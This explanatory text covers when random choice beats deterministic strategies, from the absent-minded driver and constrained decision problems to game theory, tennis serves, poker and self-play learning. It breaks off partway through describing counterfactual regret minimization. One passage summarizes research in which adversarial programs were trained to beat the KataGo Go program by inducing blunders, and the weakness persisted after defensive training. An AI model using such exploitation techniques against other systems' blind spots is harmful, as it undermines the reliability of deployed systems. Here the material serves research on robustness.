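Most kinds of forgetting don't give random choice an advantage. Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell (1957), prove that random choice can beat every deterministic strategy only if the agent can face the same situation more than once in a single run without knowing that it has been there before. They call this *absentmindedness*. If each situation occurs at most once per run and the agent's choices everywhere else stay fixed, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities it uses in any one situation. The agent can therefore switch to a single best action there without losing anything, and then do the same for every other situation in turn.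 This argument fails for the driver because the same p applies at both exits, which produces the p² in his payoff. The memoryless agent in the corridor also meets the same situation repeatedly.

An agent can forget something it learned earlier and still gain nothing from randomizing. For example, a driver who forgets a traffic report may choose a worse road, but if he makes each decision only once, some deterministic plan is as good as any random one. If a problem involves absentmindedness, meaning the agent may face the same decision again without knowing it has already faced it, then randomizing is strictly better for some assignment of payoffs.

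Researchers have disagreed about whether the driver should stick to his plan once he is on the road. If he continues with probability 2/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. On arriving at an exit, he might therefore believe that it is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now chooses a new probability of continuing for the rest of the trip, the best choice is 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only plan he would not want to change when he reconsiders in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when calculated at the bar.

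Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two ways of reasoning, while Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that planning and acting involve different considerations but create no paradox. The conflict disappears if the driver treats his behavior at the other exit as fixed at the planned 2/3 chance of continuing. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The dispute affects which probability he should use, but he randomizes either way.

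### A limit on average cost

In their argument about agents with perfect memory, Sinha and Mahajan assume that the agent may follow whichever plan earns the most, but a spending limit can rule that plan out.

Suppose an agent can take an action that earns a reward of 10 and costs 1, or one that earns 4 and costs 0, and its average cost may not exceed 0.4. Always taking the expensive action breaks the limit, so the only permitted deterministic policy is to always take the free one, which earns 4. If the agent takes the expensive action with probability q, its average cost is q and its average reward is 4 + 6q. It can therefore raise q to 0.4 and earn 6.4 on average.

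Without the limit, q could be anything from 0 to 1, and the endpoints are the two deterministic policies. The limit cuts the range off at 0.4. The reward is still linear, so its maximum is still at an endpoint, but that endpoint is now 0.4, which is a random policy.

If the agent paid a price of λ for each unit of cost instead of facing a spending limit, the expensive action would be worth 10 − λ and the free one 4. The agent should always take the expensive action if λ is below 6 and always take the free one if λ is above 6. At exactly 6 the actions tie, so every q is optimal and the price alone gives the agent no reason to choose 0.4.

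Whether the agent needs to randomize also depends on what the limit applies to. If no single action could cost more than 0.4, the expensive action would be forbidden and the agent would have nothing to randomize over. If the limit applies to a long-run average and the agent can count, it can take the expensive action on two steps out of every five and earn 6.4 without randomizing. If there is only one decision and the limit applies to its expected cost, the agent can't spread its spending over several steps, so it must randomize to earn more than 4.

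Larger problems still need little randomness. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), which is about assigning patients to treatments, uses a result from Altman (1999) that some optimal policy makes no more random choices than there are constraints. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves a continuous-time version. It counts a choice between two actions in one state as one randomization, a choice among three as two, and so on. With N cost limits and finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy has at most N randomizations in total.

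This follows from the linear program for the discounted frequencies of actions, which has one balance equation per state and one more condition for each of the N cost limits. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive frequencies is at most the number of these conditions. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one positive frequency, which leaves at most N for extra actions. A delivery robot with 1,000 states and separate limits on fuel and noise therefore has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most two states. Long-run averages lead to a similar linear program, and *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) takes the agent's action probabilities directly from its solution.

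The limit may also apply to the probability that something goes wrong at any point during a run. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best policy is then a mixture of two deterministic ones. Unlike the absent-minded driver, the agent can choose between them at random before it starts, and it keeps the chosen policy for the whole run. Suppose a careful plan costs 10 and stays safe 99% of the time, while a fast plan costs 5 and stays safe 90% of the time. If these are the only plans and the requirement is 95%, the agent can choose the fast plan with probability 4/9, which lowers the expected cost from 10 to about 7.8.

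Such a policy can be hard to defend because, in this example, every run that uses the fast plan has a 10% chance of an accident, even though the average over all runs meets the requirement. The optimal policy also depends on whether the run has been safe so far. After a violation, avoiding danger no longer helps meet the requirement, because that run already counts as unsafe. Schmid and colleagues warn that when every safe action greatly lowers the reward, the optimal policy may favor actions that are likely to violate safety.

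### Which restriction a language model is under

In the corridor and on the highway, random choice helps because the agent can use only a restricted class of policies. With the spending limit, it helps because the limit adds new corners to the set of permitted policies. A language model writing a single answer usually doesn't face the first kind of restriction. It sees the prompt and every token it has written so far, and each new token makes that text longer, so the same situation can't occur twice within one answer. By Piccione and Rubinstein's result, if the reward depends only on that answer, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one. This remains true if the model doesn't know what the user wants, because it can choose the answer that is best on average given the conversation.

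This can change during long tasks, when software deletes or shortens older text to make room. Suppose a model tries to repair a program, fails, and then loses the record of the attempt. If it then sees exactly the same text as before the attempt, a deterministic policy will try the same repair again, just as the corridor agent keeps returning to the first cell. A random policy might try something else, but a written note of what has already failed would be better still.

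A model may not use all of the text available to it. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that a driver who remembers every junction perfectly may still fail to recognize the 17th exit, because he can't draw the necessary inference. A network that responds the same way to two different stages of a task has a similar problem.

A developer might also set an average limit for a language model, such as 300 words per answer over a million different prompts. Because this is only one constraint, some optimal policy randomizes on at most one of the million prompts if they arrive with fixed frequencies. Average limits of this kind therefore give little reason to vary a model's answers. This bound on randomization doesn't cover limits on how far a policy may depart from a reference model, because those aren't linear in the probabilities.

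A model also has no memory of the answers it has given to the same prompt in separate conversations. This makes no difference if each answer earns its own reward and the rewards are added up. But if the reward depends on the best of several answers, the model, like the driver, meets the same situation several times without knowing which time it is, and random choice can again increase the expected reward.

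## Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors: why a predictable player loses

In rock-paper-scissors, every pure strategy has a counter, since paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, a player who always picks rock loses 1 per round to an opponent who notices and plays paper. Montúfar and colleagues use this game as their classical example of a problem with no good deterministic policy, because the opponent can learn any fixed choice over repeated rounds.

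A player who is only partly predictable loses less. Suppose someone picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. If the player's probabilities are r for rock, p for paper and s for scissors, the opponent earns r − s with paper, p − r with scissors and s − p with rock. These three numbers add to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero. They are all zero only when r = p = s = 1/3, so equal thirds is the only mix that no opponent can exploit.

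Besides using rock, paper and scissors equally often, a player has to make each choice independently of the ones before it. A player who goes through the three in a fixed order uses each one a third of the time, but loses every round to anyone who spots the order.

### The theorems of von Neumann and Nash

The penalty kicks from the first section show what mixing achieves. If the kicker must commit to one side and the keeper knows which, the kicker should shoot right and will score 70% of the time. If the keeper must commit and the kicker knows which side, the keeper should dive left and will concede 93% of the time. The difference of 23 percentage points is the advantage of moving second. It disappears when players can commit to a mix, because either player's equilibrium mix holds the scoring rate at just under 80% whatever the other does.

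John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes this gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Let U(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff when the players use the mixes x and y. The *minimax theorem* is

maxₓ minᵧ U(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ U(x, y).

The left side is the most the first player can secure by announcing a mix and letting the opponent reply. The right side is the most the first player can get if the opponent announces a mix first. Both sides equal the *value* of the game, which is 0 for rock-paper-scissors. The theorem guarantees each player a mix that secures this value even against an opponent who knows the mix exactly, provided that the opponent can't foresee the individual draws. In some games the two sides are equal even when both players are limited to pure strategies, and then neither player needs to randomize.

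The theorem can fail if there are infinitely many strategies. Suppose each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. If one player announces a mix, the other can almost always win by naming a large enough number.

John Nash extended the existence result in 1950 to all games with finitely many players and strategies, whether or not the players' interests conflict. Every such game has at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. This guarantee is weaker because there can be several equilibria with different payoffs, and an equilibrium strategy may do badly if the other player doesn't follow the same equilibrium. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) discusses a game in which two players each get $1.80 if both choose H, $0.90 if both choose L, and nothing if their choices differ. It is an equilibrium for both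 to choose H or for both to choose L. In a third equilibrium, both players randomize, choosing L with probability 2/3, and each expects only $0.60, which is less than they would get in either of the other two.

### Why the opponent's payoffs set a player's mix

In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Goeree and Holt changed one of the prizes to see how people would respond. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, writes their game in a general form, in which Row's prize for one of the two matches is k times a base prize. In units of the base prize, with Row's payoff first, the game is:

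| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Suppose k is above 1 and Row plays Top with probability p. Column then earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from Left and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from Right. If p is above 1/2, Column should always play Right, but then Row would rather play Bottom. If p is below 1/2, Column should always play Left, but then Row would rather play Top. Column is indifferent only when p = 1/2, so this is Row's equilibrium mix for every k above 1.

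Column must likewise play Left with a probability q that makes Row indifferent. Row earns kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, and these are equal when q = 1/k. If k rises from 2 to 8, Column cuts the probability of Left from one half to one eighth, while Row's mix doesn't change.

Row's mix stays the same even though one of Row's prizes is now four times as large, because any lean toward Top would make Column play Right all the time. The point at which Column switches depends on Column's own prizes, which haven't changed. The larger prize instead makes Column play Left less often, so Row's average payoff rises only from 1.5 to 1.875.

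The same method gives the mixes for penalty kicks. If the keeper dives left with probability q, the kicker scores 58q + 95(1 − q) percent of the time by shooting left and 93q + 70(1 − q) percent by shooting right. The two rates are equal when q = 25/60, or about 42%. The kicker makes the keeper indifferent by shooting left with probability 23/60, or about 38%.

With k = 8 the game is no longer zero-sum, so Row's equilibrium mix, which is even, doesn't guarantee Row's equilibrium payoff of 1.875. Column does equally well with Left or Right against an even mix, but if Column always plays Right, Row's average falls to 1.5. To guarantee an average of 1.875, Row would have to play Top only one time in eight. In the zero-sum version, where k = 2, the even mix is both Row's equilibrium mix and the one that guarantees Row's equilibrium payoff.

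Goeree and Holt had students play three versions once each for real money, with a base prize of 40 cents.

| Row's top-left prize | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.44 (k = 1.1) | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |
| $0.80 (k = 2) | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| $3.20 (k = 8) | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |

The students in Row's position based their choices on their own prizes, and those in Column's position seem to have expected this. Foster found that language models in Row's position tend to do the same. In the third version, a Column player who chose Right earned 78 cents on average, compared with 60 in equilibrium. Top was still the better choice for Row against these opponents, because they played Left 16% of the time. Top earned about 85 cents and Bottom about 74.

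Even with experience, players still favor the action with the larger prize. In a similar game studied by Jack Ochs, Row players still chose Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) explains this by assuming that people choose better actions more often but not always. In its model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(payoff/μ), where μ measures the noise in people's choices, and each player takes the other's noise into account. A larger prize for Top therefore raises the probability that Row chooses it. With noise alone, the model predicted a stronger preference for Top than Ochs had observed. It fitted better once it also allowed for risk aversion, which makes a large prize count for less than its face value.

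### Why randomize if every action earns the same?

In a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses are equally good against the opponent's mix. Against someone who plays equal thirds in rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock earns 0 on average, the same as any other strategy. So it's not obvious why anyone should randomize.

Always choosing rock earns 0 on average against an opponent who plays equal thirds, but the opponent may notice and switch to paper. Mixing protects against opponents who learn from past rounds, have studied the player's habits, or can work out how the player thinks. This is a strong reason to randomize in a long match, or when a computer program plays the same game thousands of times against people who can share what they learn. It is a weaker reason in a single round against a stranger who knows nothing about the player.

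John Harsanyi (1973) gave a second answer, that players may produce the equilibrium frequencies without randomizing. Suppose, in the game with the $3.20 prize, Row has a slight private preference for or against Top, equally likely to be worth anything from −4 to +4 cents, and Column has the same for Left. Neither player knows the other's preference. In equilibrium, Row plays Top when Row's preference for it is above about −0.3 cents, and Column plays Left when Column's preference for it is above about 3 cents. Each player almost always has a single best action, but an observer who can't see the preferences sees Top 53.7% of the time and Left 12.6%. If the preferences are ten times smaller, the frequencies are 50.4% and 12.5%, almost exactly those of the mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi called this *purification* and proved that it works for almost all finite games.

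Larger moods move the frequencies away from the mixed equilibrium. If the moods range from −40 to +40 cents, Row plays Top 80% of the time and Column plays Left 20% of the time. Goeree and Holt observed the same kind of deviation, and Goeree and colleagues note that their model of noisy choice is closely related to Harsanyi's.

Purification also shows that a player needs to be unpredictable to the opponent, which doesn't always require chance. A computer's pseudorandom numbers follow a fixed rule, but they work as well as coin tosses if the opponent can't learn the number that starts the sequence. Similarly, a player who follows a deterministic rule based on private information is safe only as long as that information stays private and keeps changing.

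A third answer is that a mix describes what the opponent believes. A kicker may have firmly decided to shoot right, but the keeper doesn't know this and gives it a probability of 62%. Given that belief, both sides are equally good for the keeper. The equilibrium is then a pair of consistent beliefs, and neither player has to randomize. This interpretation removes the puzzle, but it doesn't help the kicker choose a side, since both are equally good. Anyone writing a policy that opponents will study still needs the first answer.

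### What mixing gives up

Playing each move a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors earns an average of 0 per round against any opponent. Always playing paper would earn 1 per round against an opponent who always plays rock. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, equal thirds gives up 0.25 per round. As with the kicker, the best response to either opponent is deterministic.

In other games, an equilibrium strategy can profit from some mistakes. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option that lost to the other three, a player who chose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability would win whenever the opponent picked it. But that player would still gain nothing on average from an opponent who played only rock, paper and scissors in unequal proportions.

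A player can also compromise by playing paper with probability w and equal thirds otherwise. This earns an average of 0.25w per round against the opponent who favors rock. If the opponent is setting a trap and switches to scissors, the player loses an average of w per round. For any w above zero, the compromise is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of a trap is below 20%. A player who wants to limit the possible loss can keep w small.

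### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Economists have used professional sports to test whether people can learn to mix well, because athletes have practiced for years and have a lot at stake, while laboratory subjects are usually new to the game and play for small amounts.

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, studied first serves in ten important men's matches played between 1974 and 1997. They modeled each point as a game in which the server chooses left or right and the receiver guesses a side. The payoffs depend on who is serving and from which half of the court, so each match contains four such games, for a total of 40 games and 3,026 serves.

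They couldn't calculate the equilibrium mixes, because a video doesn't reveal which way the receiver was leaning. But they could test whether serves to each side won equally often, which must be true if the receiver is mixing correctly. Servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right. The difference was significant at the 5% level in only one of the 40 games, and chance alone would produce about two. A joint test of all 40 gave a p-value of 0.852, which is no evidence against equal win rates.

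The order of the serves fitted the theory less well. Walker and Wooders counted *runs*, unbroken strings of serves to the same side, and found too many for random play (p = 0.001). The players switched sides too often, as people generally do when they try to produce a random sequence. A receiver who noticed this could guess the next serve slightly better than chance. But switching isn't necessarily a mistake, because equilibrium play can contain patterns if a serve's quality depends on where the previous one went.

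Walker and Wooders applied the same tests to a laboratory experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times for a nickel a round. The equilibrium was to play the joker with probability 0.4 and each of three other cards with probability 0.2. Win rates differed significantly for 10 of the 50 players, and the joint test decisively rejected equal win rates. The laboratory players also tended more strongly to switch.

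The tennis result would be weaker evidence if the test were likely to miss real mistakes. Walker and Wooders checked this with a numerical example in which the receiver should guess left two-thirds of the time. If every receiver guessed left half the time instead, serves to the left would win 68.5% of points and serves to the right 61%. The joint test would detect this difference in 58% of samples the size of the tennis data. It would almost always detect larger mistakes, such as guessing left 40% of the time.

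Studies of penalty kicks came to similar conclusions. In *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) examined 459 kicks. A kicker rarely faces the same keeper often enough to test each pairing separately, so they treated keepers as identical and pooled the kicks. They didn't reject equilibrium play, but they didn't claim to have proved it either. Palacios-Huerta's larger study, the source of the scoring rates used above, found stronger support for equilibrium play and none of the excessive switching that Walker and Wooders had seen in tennis.

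Larger tennis datasets have given mixed results. Hsu, Huang and Tang (2007) added matches by women and juniors, and found equal win rates and no excessive switching. *Nash at Wimbledon* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2016) used ball-tracking data on about half a million serves. Play by highly ranked men was consistent with equal win rates, but play by lower-ranked men and by women was not. For women's first serves, about 45% of the weight of the p-values lay below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected under equilibrium play. Even so, the women's play was much closer to the theory than that of O'Neill's subjects.

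*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) also challenges the result for the best men. It covers ten of the strongest servers from 2010 to 2015, divides serves into three directions instead of two, and separates pressure points, such as those that could lead to the loss of a service game, from ordinary ones. If players followed the same equilibrium mix on every point, all three directions would have equal win rates within each group of points, and the mix wouldn't change under pressure. A joint test rejected this with 99% confidence. Most of the significant results disappeared when the researchers analyzed pressure points and ordinary points together.

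Most of these players used their best serves more often on pressure points. John Isner's strongest serve from the left half of the court was the wide one, but on ordinary points he more often served down the middle. He may have been right if opponents return a serve better once they have seen it many times. The result therefore counts against the assumption that every point is a separate game with the same payoffs, but it doesn't prove that the players were careless.

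A player who mixes serves evenly overall can still be predictable if he saves a favorite serve for the most important points. *Minimax Under Pressure* reports that John McEnroe divided his serves from the left half of the court almost evenly in the 1980 Wimbledon final, but sent only 20% of them down the middle when the score was 30–40. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Björn Borg was moving toward the other side before McEnroe served.

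Together, the studies suggest that experts come much closer to equilibrium than beginners do. They don't show that experts choose like a random number generator, and a test that combines different situations can hide habits that an opponent could exploit.

### An unknown environment as an opponent

Random choice can also help an agent that has no opponent but doesn't know what environment it is in. Suppose a rescue team has time to search only one of two valleys for a lost hiker. If the hiker is in the valley the team searches, the search succeeds with probability 0.9 in the first valley and 0.6 in the second. The team has no idea how likely the hiker is to be in each valley.

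Either deterministic plan has a worst-case success rate of 0, since the hiker may be in the other valley. If the team searches the first valley with probability x, it succeeds with probability 0.9x if the hiker is there and 0.6(1 − x) if the hiker is in the second. The smaller of these probabilities is highest when they are equal, at x = 0.4, so randomizing raises the worst-case success rate from 0 to 0.36.

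The calculation treats nature as an opponent that places the hiker where the team's plan works worst. If nature must also choose a probability distribution, the worst one for the team puts the hiker in the first valley with probability 0.4. Searching either valley then succeeds with probability 0.36, so the two sides of the minimax equation are equal.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, study the same game with MDPs in place of valleys. The agent picks a policy, and nature picks a *prior*, a probability for each possible MDP. The game has a value when there are finitely many possible MDPs, each with finitely many states, actions and steps. They also note that for any given prior, some deterministic policy is optimal. This agrees with the theorem about fixed environments, but such a policy is only a best response to that prior. In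 the rescue example, always searching the first valley is a best response to the worst prior, but it fails completely if the hiker is in the second.

Randomizing helps even if nature knows the team's probabilities. In that case nature doesn't need to randomize, because it can pick the worst environment for that policy. But if nature could see the result of the team's coin toss before placing the hiker, the worst case would be 0 again. The 0.36 is an average over the team's random choice, so on any particular day the team may still search the wrong valley.

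Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, apply the idea to systems such as drones flying in uncertain wind. They sample possible environments and treat the sample as the adversary. The agent's pure strategies are its deterministic policies, and an equilibrium mix gives the probability of drawing each one at the start and following it throughout. Solving this game directly takes a lot of computation, because the payoff table has a row for every deterministic policy, and even the maze with 20 junctions has over a trillion policies. They also propose a method that avoids building the table by adjusting the action probabilities in each state.

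Preparing for the worst environment can lead to absurd results if the list of possible environments is too broad. If the hiker might be in neither valley, every plan has a worst-case success rate of 0, and the criterion no longer favors any of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore concentrate on regret, which is how much worse the team does than someone who knew the true environment. A hiker who is in neither valley adds no regret, because nobody could have found them. In the rescue example, the team's regret is 0.9(1 − x) if the hiker is in the first valley and 0.6x if the hiker is in the second. The larger of the two is smallest at x = 0.6, so the team should still randomize but now favor the first valley instead of the second.

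## Go and poker: why hidden information calls for random play

Having an opponent isn't by itself a reason to randomize. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The first player should take one stone, leaving nine, and then take two whenever her opponent takes one and one whenever her opponent takes two. Her opponent then always faces a multiple of three, and she takes the last stone. She would win even if she announced this plan before the game, whereas a goalkeeper who announced which way he would dive would concede more goals.

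The opponent in the stone game sees every move before replying, so choosing a move by coin toss would hide nothing from him. Chess and Go players also move in turn and see everything that has happened, which game theorists call *perfect information*. In every finite zero-sum game with perfect information, each player has an optimal pure strategy.

### Working backwards from the end

The proof uses backward induction to label each position with its value to the first player. It starts with the positions in which any move ends the game. If it is the first player's turn, the label is the largest payoff she can reach. If it is the second player's turn, the label is her smallest possible payoff, since her gain is his loss. If a die decides the next move, the label is her average payoff. The same rules then use these labels to label the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the starting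 position, whose label we call v.

If the first player always moves to a position with the highest label, her own moves leave the label unchanged, because each of her positions has the label of its best successor. The second player's moves can't lower it, because each of his positions has the label of the successor that is worst for her. Randomizing doesn't help him, since an average of labels can't be below the smallest one. Dice leave the label unchanged on average. So her expected payoff is at least v whatever he does. By the same argument, he can keep it to at most v by always moving to a position with the lowest label. The two sides of the minimax theorem are therefore equal here without mixing.

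The argument holds only if each player knows the current position and the value of a position does not depend on how the players reached it. As in a maze, a player may choose randomly between equally good moves but never needs to.

Some games have no last move to work backwards from. *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2016) studies games that resemble MDPs, except that each state belongs to one of two opponents, who chooses the action there. The paper proves that if, for a given way of totaling rewards, a single agent always has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, then both players in the two-player game have one too. The theorem about mazes therefore extends to two opponents in the same maze, as long as they take turns and see everything.

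### Where pure strategies stop being enough

*Randomness for Free*, by Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, classifies zero-sum games by what the players see and whether they move in turn or at the same time. Pure strategies do as well as random ones if both players see everything and move in turn. They also do as well if there is only one player and that player remembers the past, even without seeing the whole state. Every other class includes games in which randomness helps.

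One example is a guessing game in which an opponent hides a ball under one of two cups and the guesser wins by picking the right cup. After a wrong guess, they play again. If the guesser follows a deterministic rule, however complicated, an opponent who knows the rule can put the ball under the other cup every time. A guesser who tosses a coin has an even chance in each round, and so eventually wins with probability 1.

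Simultaneous moves are a form of hidden information, because neither player sees the other's choice in time to react. Fan and Farina (2026) illustrate this with matching pennies in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. If the second player can see the first player's coin, her best policy is deterministic, since she can always show the side that wins. If the first coin is face down, she has to choose each side with probability 1/2 in equilibrium.

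Some games with hidden information don't require randomness. In Hex, two players place stones on a board, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. In Dark Hex, they can't see each other's stones, and a player who tries an occupied cell has to pick another. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) found a deterministic strategy that always wins for the first player on a 3×3 board. They checked it against an opponent who chooses every move at random. Such an opponent has some chance of playing any sequence of moves, so a strategy that beats it with probability 1 beats every opponent. They suspect that the first player has no such strategy on a 4×4 board.

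### Why a superhuman Go program can still lose

Backward induction proves that an optimal pure strategy for Go exists, but the game has far too many positions for anyone to work through them all. Go programs estimate the value of a position with a neural network and search a limited number of moves ahead, so they only approximate optimal play.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, exploited the errors in one such approximation. They trained programs, called adversarial policies, specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. They don't play Go well in general, but win by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without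 computer help.

Wang and colleagues also attacked versions of KataGo that had been trained to defend against the attack, and the core weakness was still there. This suggests that seeing examples of a trick doesn't necessarily correct the misjudgment the trick exploits.

Playing at random would keep an opponent from repeating a winning game move for move, but it helps only if the program gives enough probability to a good move, and a program that misjudges a position can't identify the good moves. If it falls for a certain kind of trap with probability 1/2 each time, and the opponent can set five such traps in a game, the program avoids them all only about 3% of the time. Random moves would also make it weaker in positions that it judges correctly.

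Randomness would be more useful if a player could choose between programs with different weaknesses. Suppose program A loses only to one trick and program B only to another, and the opponent has to commit to one trick before knowing which program it faces. Choosing between A and B by coin toss then halves the opponent's chance of success. The opponent can't see which program is playing, so the game has hidden information even though the board is fully visible. But the benefit disappears if both programs fall for the same trick, and the attack on KataGo also worked on other programs. Randomness here would mostly make a weakness harder to find, so a program that judged positions correctly wouldn't need it.

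### A poker game with one bet

Even a perfect poker player has information to hide. In a simple game with one bet, the pot starts with one chip. The bettor has an ace or a queen with equal probability, and only the bettor knows which. The caller always has a king. The bettor can check, in which case the player with the higher card wins the pot, or bet one chip. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding one chip, in which case the player with the higher card wins all three chips.

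With an ace, betting is always at least as good as checking. Checking wins 1, while betting wins 1 if the caller folds and 2 if the caller calls, not counting the bettor's own chip. The decision is harder with a queen. Checking earns 0, while bluffing with a bet wins 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls.

Suppose a fraction f of the bettor's bets are bluffs. A call wins 2 chips against a bluff and loses 1 against an ace, so it earns 2f − (1 − f) = 3f − 1 on average, and folding earns 0. The caller is indifferent when f = 1/3. Since the bettor always bets with an ace, and aces and queens are equally common, the bettor must bluff with half the queens to reach this fraction. If the caller calls with probability c, a bluff earns (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c on average. The bettor is indifferent between bluffing and checking when c = 1/2. In equilibrium, one third of bets are bluffs and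 the caller calls half the time.

The table gives the bettor's average winnings per hand. The caller gets the rest of the original chip.

| Bettor's play with a queen | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bluffs half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The caller can gain 0.25 chips per hand compared with equilibrium by folding to every bet if the bettor never bluffs, or by calling every bet if the bettor always bluffs. Against the equilibrium strategy in the middle row, every choice the caller makes has the same average result.

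Bluffs earn nothing on average in equilibrium, but they give the caller a reason to call some bets, including those made with aces. Aces then earn 1.5 chips on average instead of the 1 they would earn if the caller always folded. The right amount of bluffing depends on the bet size. For a bet of B chips into a pot of 1, the same calculation gives B/(1 + 2B) as the fraction of bets that should be bluffs and 1/(1 + B) as the probability of calling. With a bet of 2, for example, 40% of bets are bluffs and the caller calls one time in three.

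Backward induction fails here because the caller can't assign a fixed value to the position "facing a bet". A call is worth 3f − 1, and f depends on what the bettor would have done with the other card. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe this as the central difficulty of such games. In chess or Go, a player can choose the move that leads to the most valuable position. With hidden information, the value of a decision also depends on the policies the players followed earlier, including what they would have done in situations that didn't occur.

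The players can get their randomness from the cards. Suppose each card is equally likely to be red or black, and color doesn't affect who wins. The bettor can then bluff with red queens and check with black ones, while the caller calls with red kings and folds with black ones. Both policies are deterministic, because each player always does the same thing with the same card. Yet neither player can exploit the other, even after learning the rule, because neither can see the color of the other's card before deciding. This is another example of Harsanyi's purification, with card colors in place of private preferences.

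### Why self-play goes in circles

Programs often learn games through *self-play*, in which they play against copies of themselves and shift probability toward the actions that earn more. This is a natural way to approach a pure optimum in Go, but in the poker game it runs into the same problem as the goalkeeper and the kicker.

Suppose the bettor starts by never bluffing. The caller's best response is to fold to every bet, and the bettor's best response to that is to bluff every time. The caller then calls every time, the bettor stops bluffing, and the cycle starts again. Each player correctly maximizes expected reward against the other's current policy, so each response is deterministic. The bettor's winnings alternate between 0.5 and 1 without settling at the equilibrium value of 0.75.

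Small adjustments don't remove the cycle. Let b be the probability of bluffing with a queen and c the probability of calling. Under the replicator equation, using each player's average reward over all hands, the log-odds of bluffing change at the rate 1/2 − c and the log-odds of calling change at the rate b − 1/2. When the caller calls less than half the time, bluffing increases. Once the bettor bluffs more than half the time, calling increases, and bluffing starts to decline when the probability of calling passes one half. The pair (b, c) moves around the equilibrium in a closed loop.

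When the players update in discrete steps, the loop becomes an outward spiral. If both update at the same time with a step size of 1, using the multiplicative rule from the discussion of slot machines, each update near the equilibrium multiplies their distance from it by about 1.03. The distance doubles roughly every 23 updates, and the players drift toward nearly deterministic policies that switch back and forth.

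Rudolph and colleagues note that policy gradient methods in self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in games with hidden information, and can produce policies that are as exploitable as possible. Methods that can represent only deterministic policies can't reach a mixed equilibrium.

### Averaging over past play

Although the players never stop at the equilibrium, they spend time on every side of it. This suggests using an average of their past strategies instead of the latest one.

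*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, works as follows:

1. Each player starts with any strategy.
2. In each round, each player finds a best response to the average of everything the other has played so far.
3. Each player adds this response to their own average.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3, and the final averages are the result.

Suppose that in the poker game the bettor starts by never bluffing, the caller starts by always folding, and an indifferent player repeats their previous choice. The bettor's average bluffing rate climbs to 86% by round 7, falls to 29% by round 21, rises to 65% by round 43 and falls to 38% by round 73. The swings get smaller and the average approaches 50%. But in any single round the bettor's strategy is still to bluff either always or never, so only the average strategy is safe to use.

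Rudolph and colleagues explain that a player can play the average in a longer game by picking one past round at random before the game starts and following that round's strategy to the end. The drawback is that fictitious play takes a lot of computation in a large game, because it may need a great many best responses and finding each one is a separate reinforcement learning problem.

*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) avoids computing a complete best response each time. It keeps a running total for every action in every situation that a player can distinguish, such as "I have a queen and must decide whether to bet". Each round has three steps:

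1. For each action, calculate how much more it would have earned than the current mix of actions. This difference is the action's regret.
2. Multiply it by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring about the situation if the player tried to reach it, and add the result to the action's total.
3. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative.

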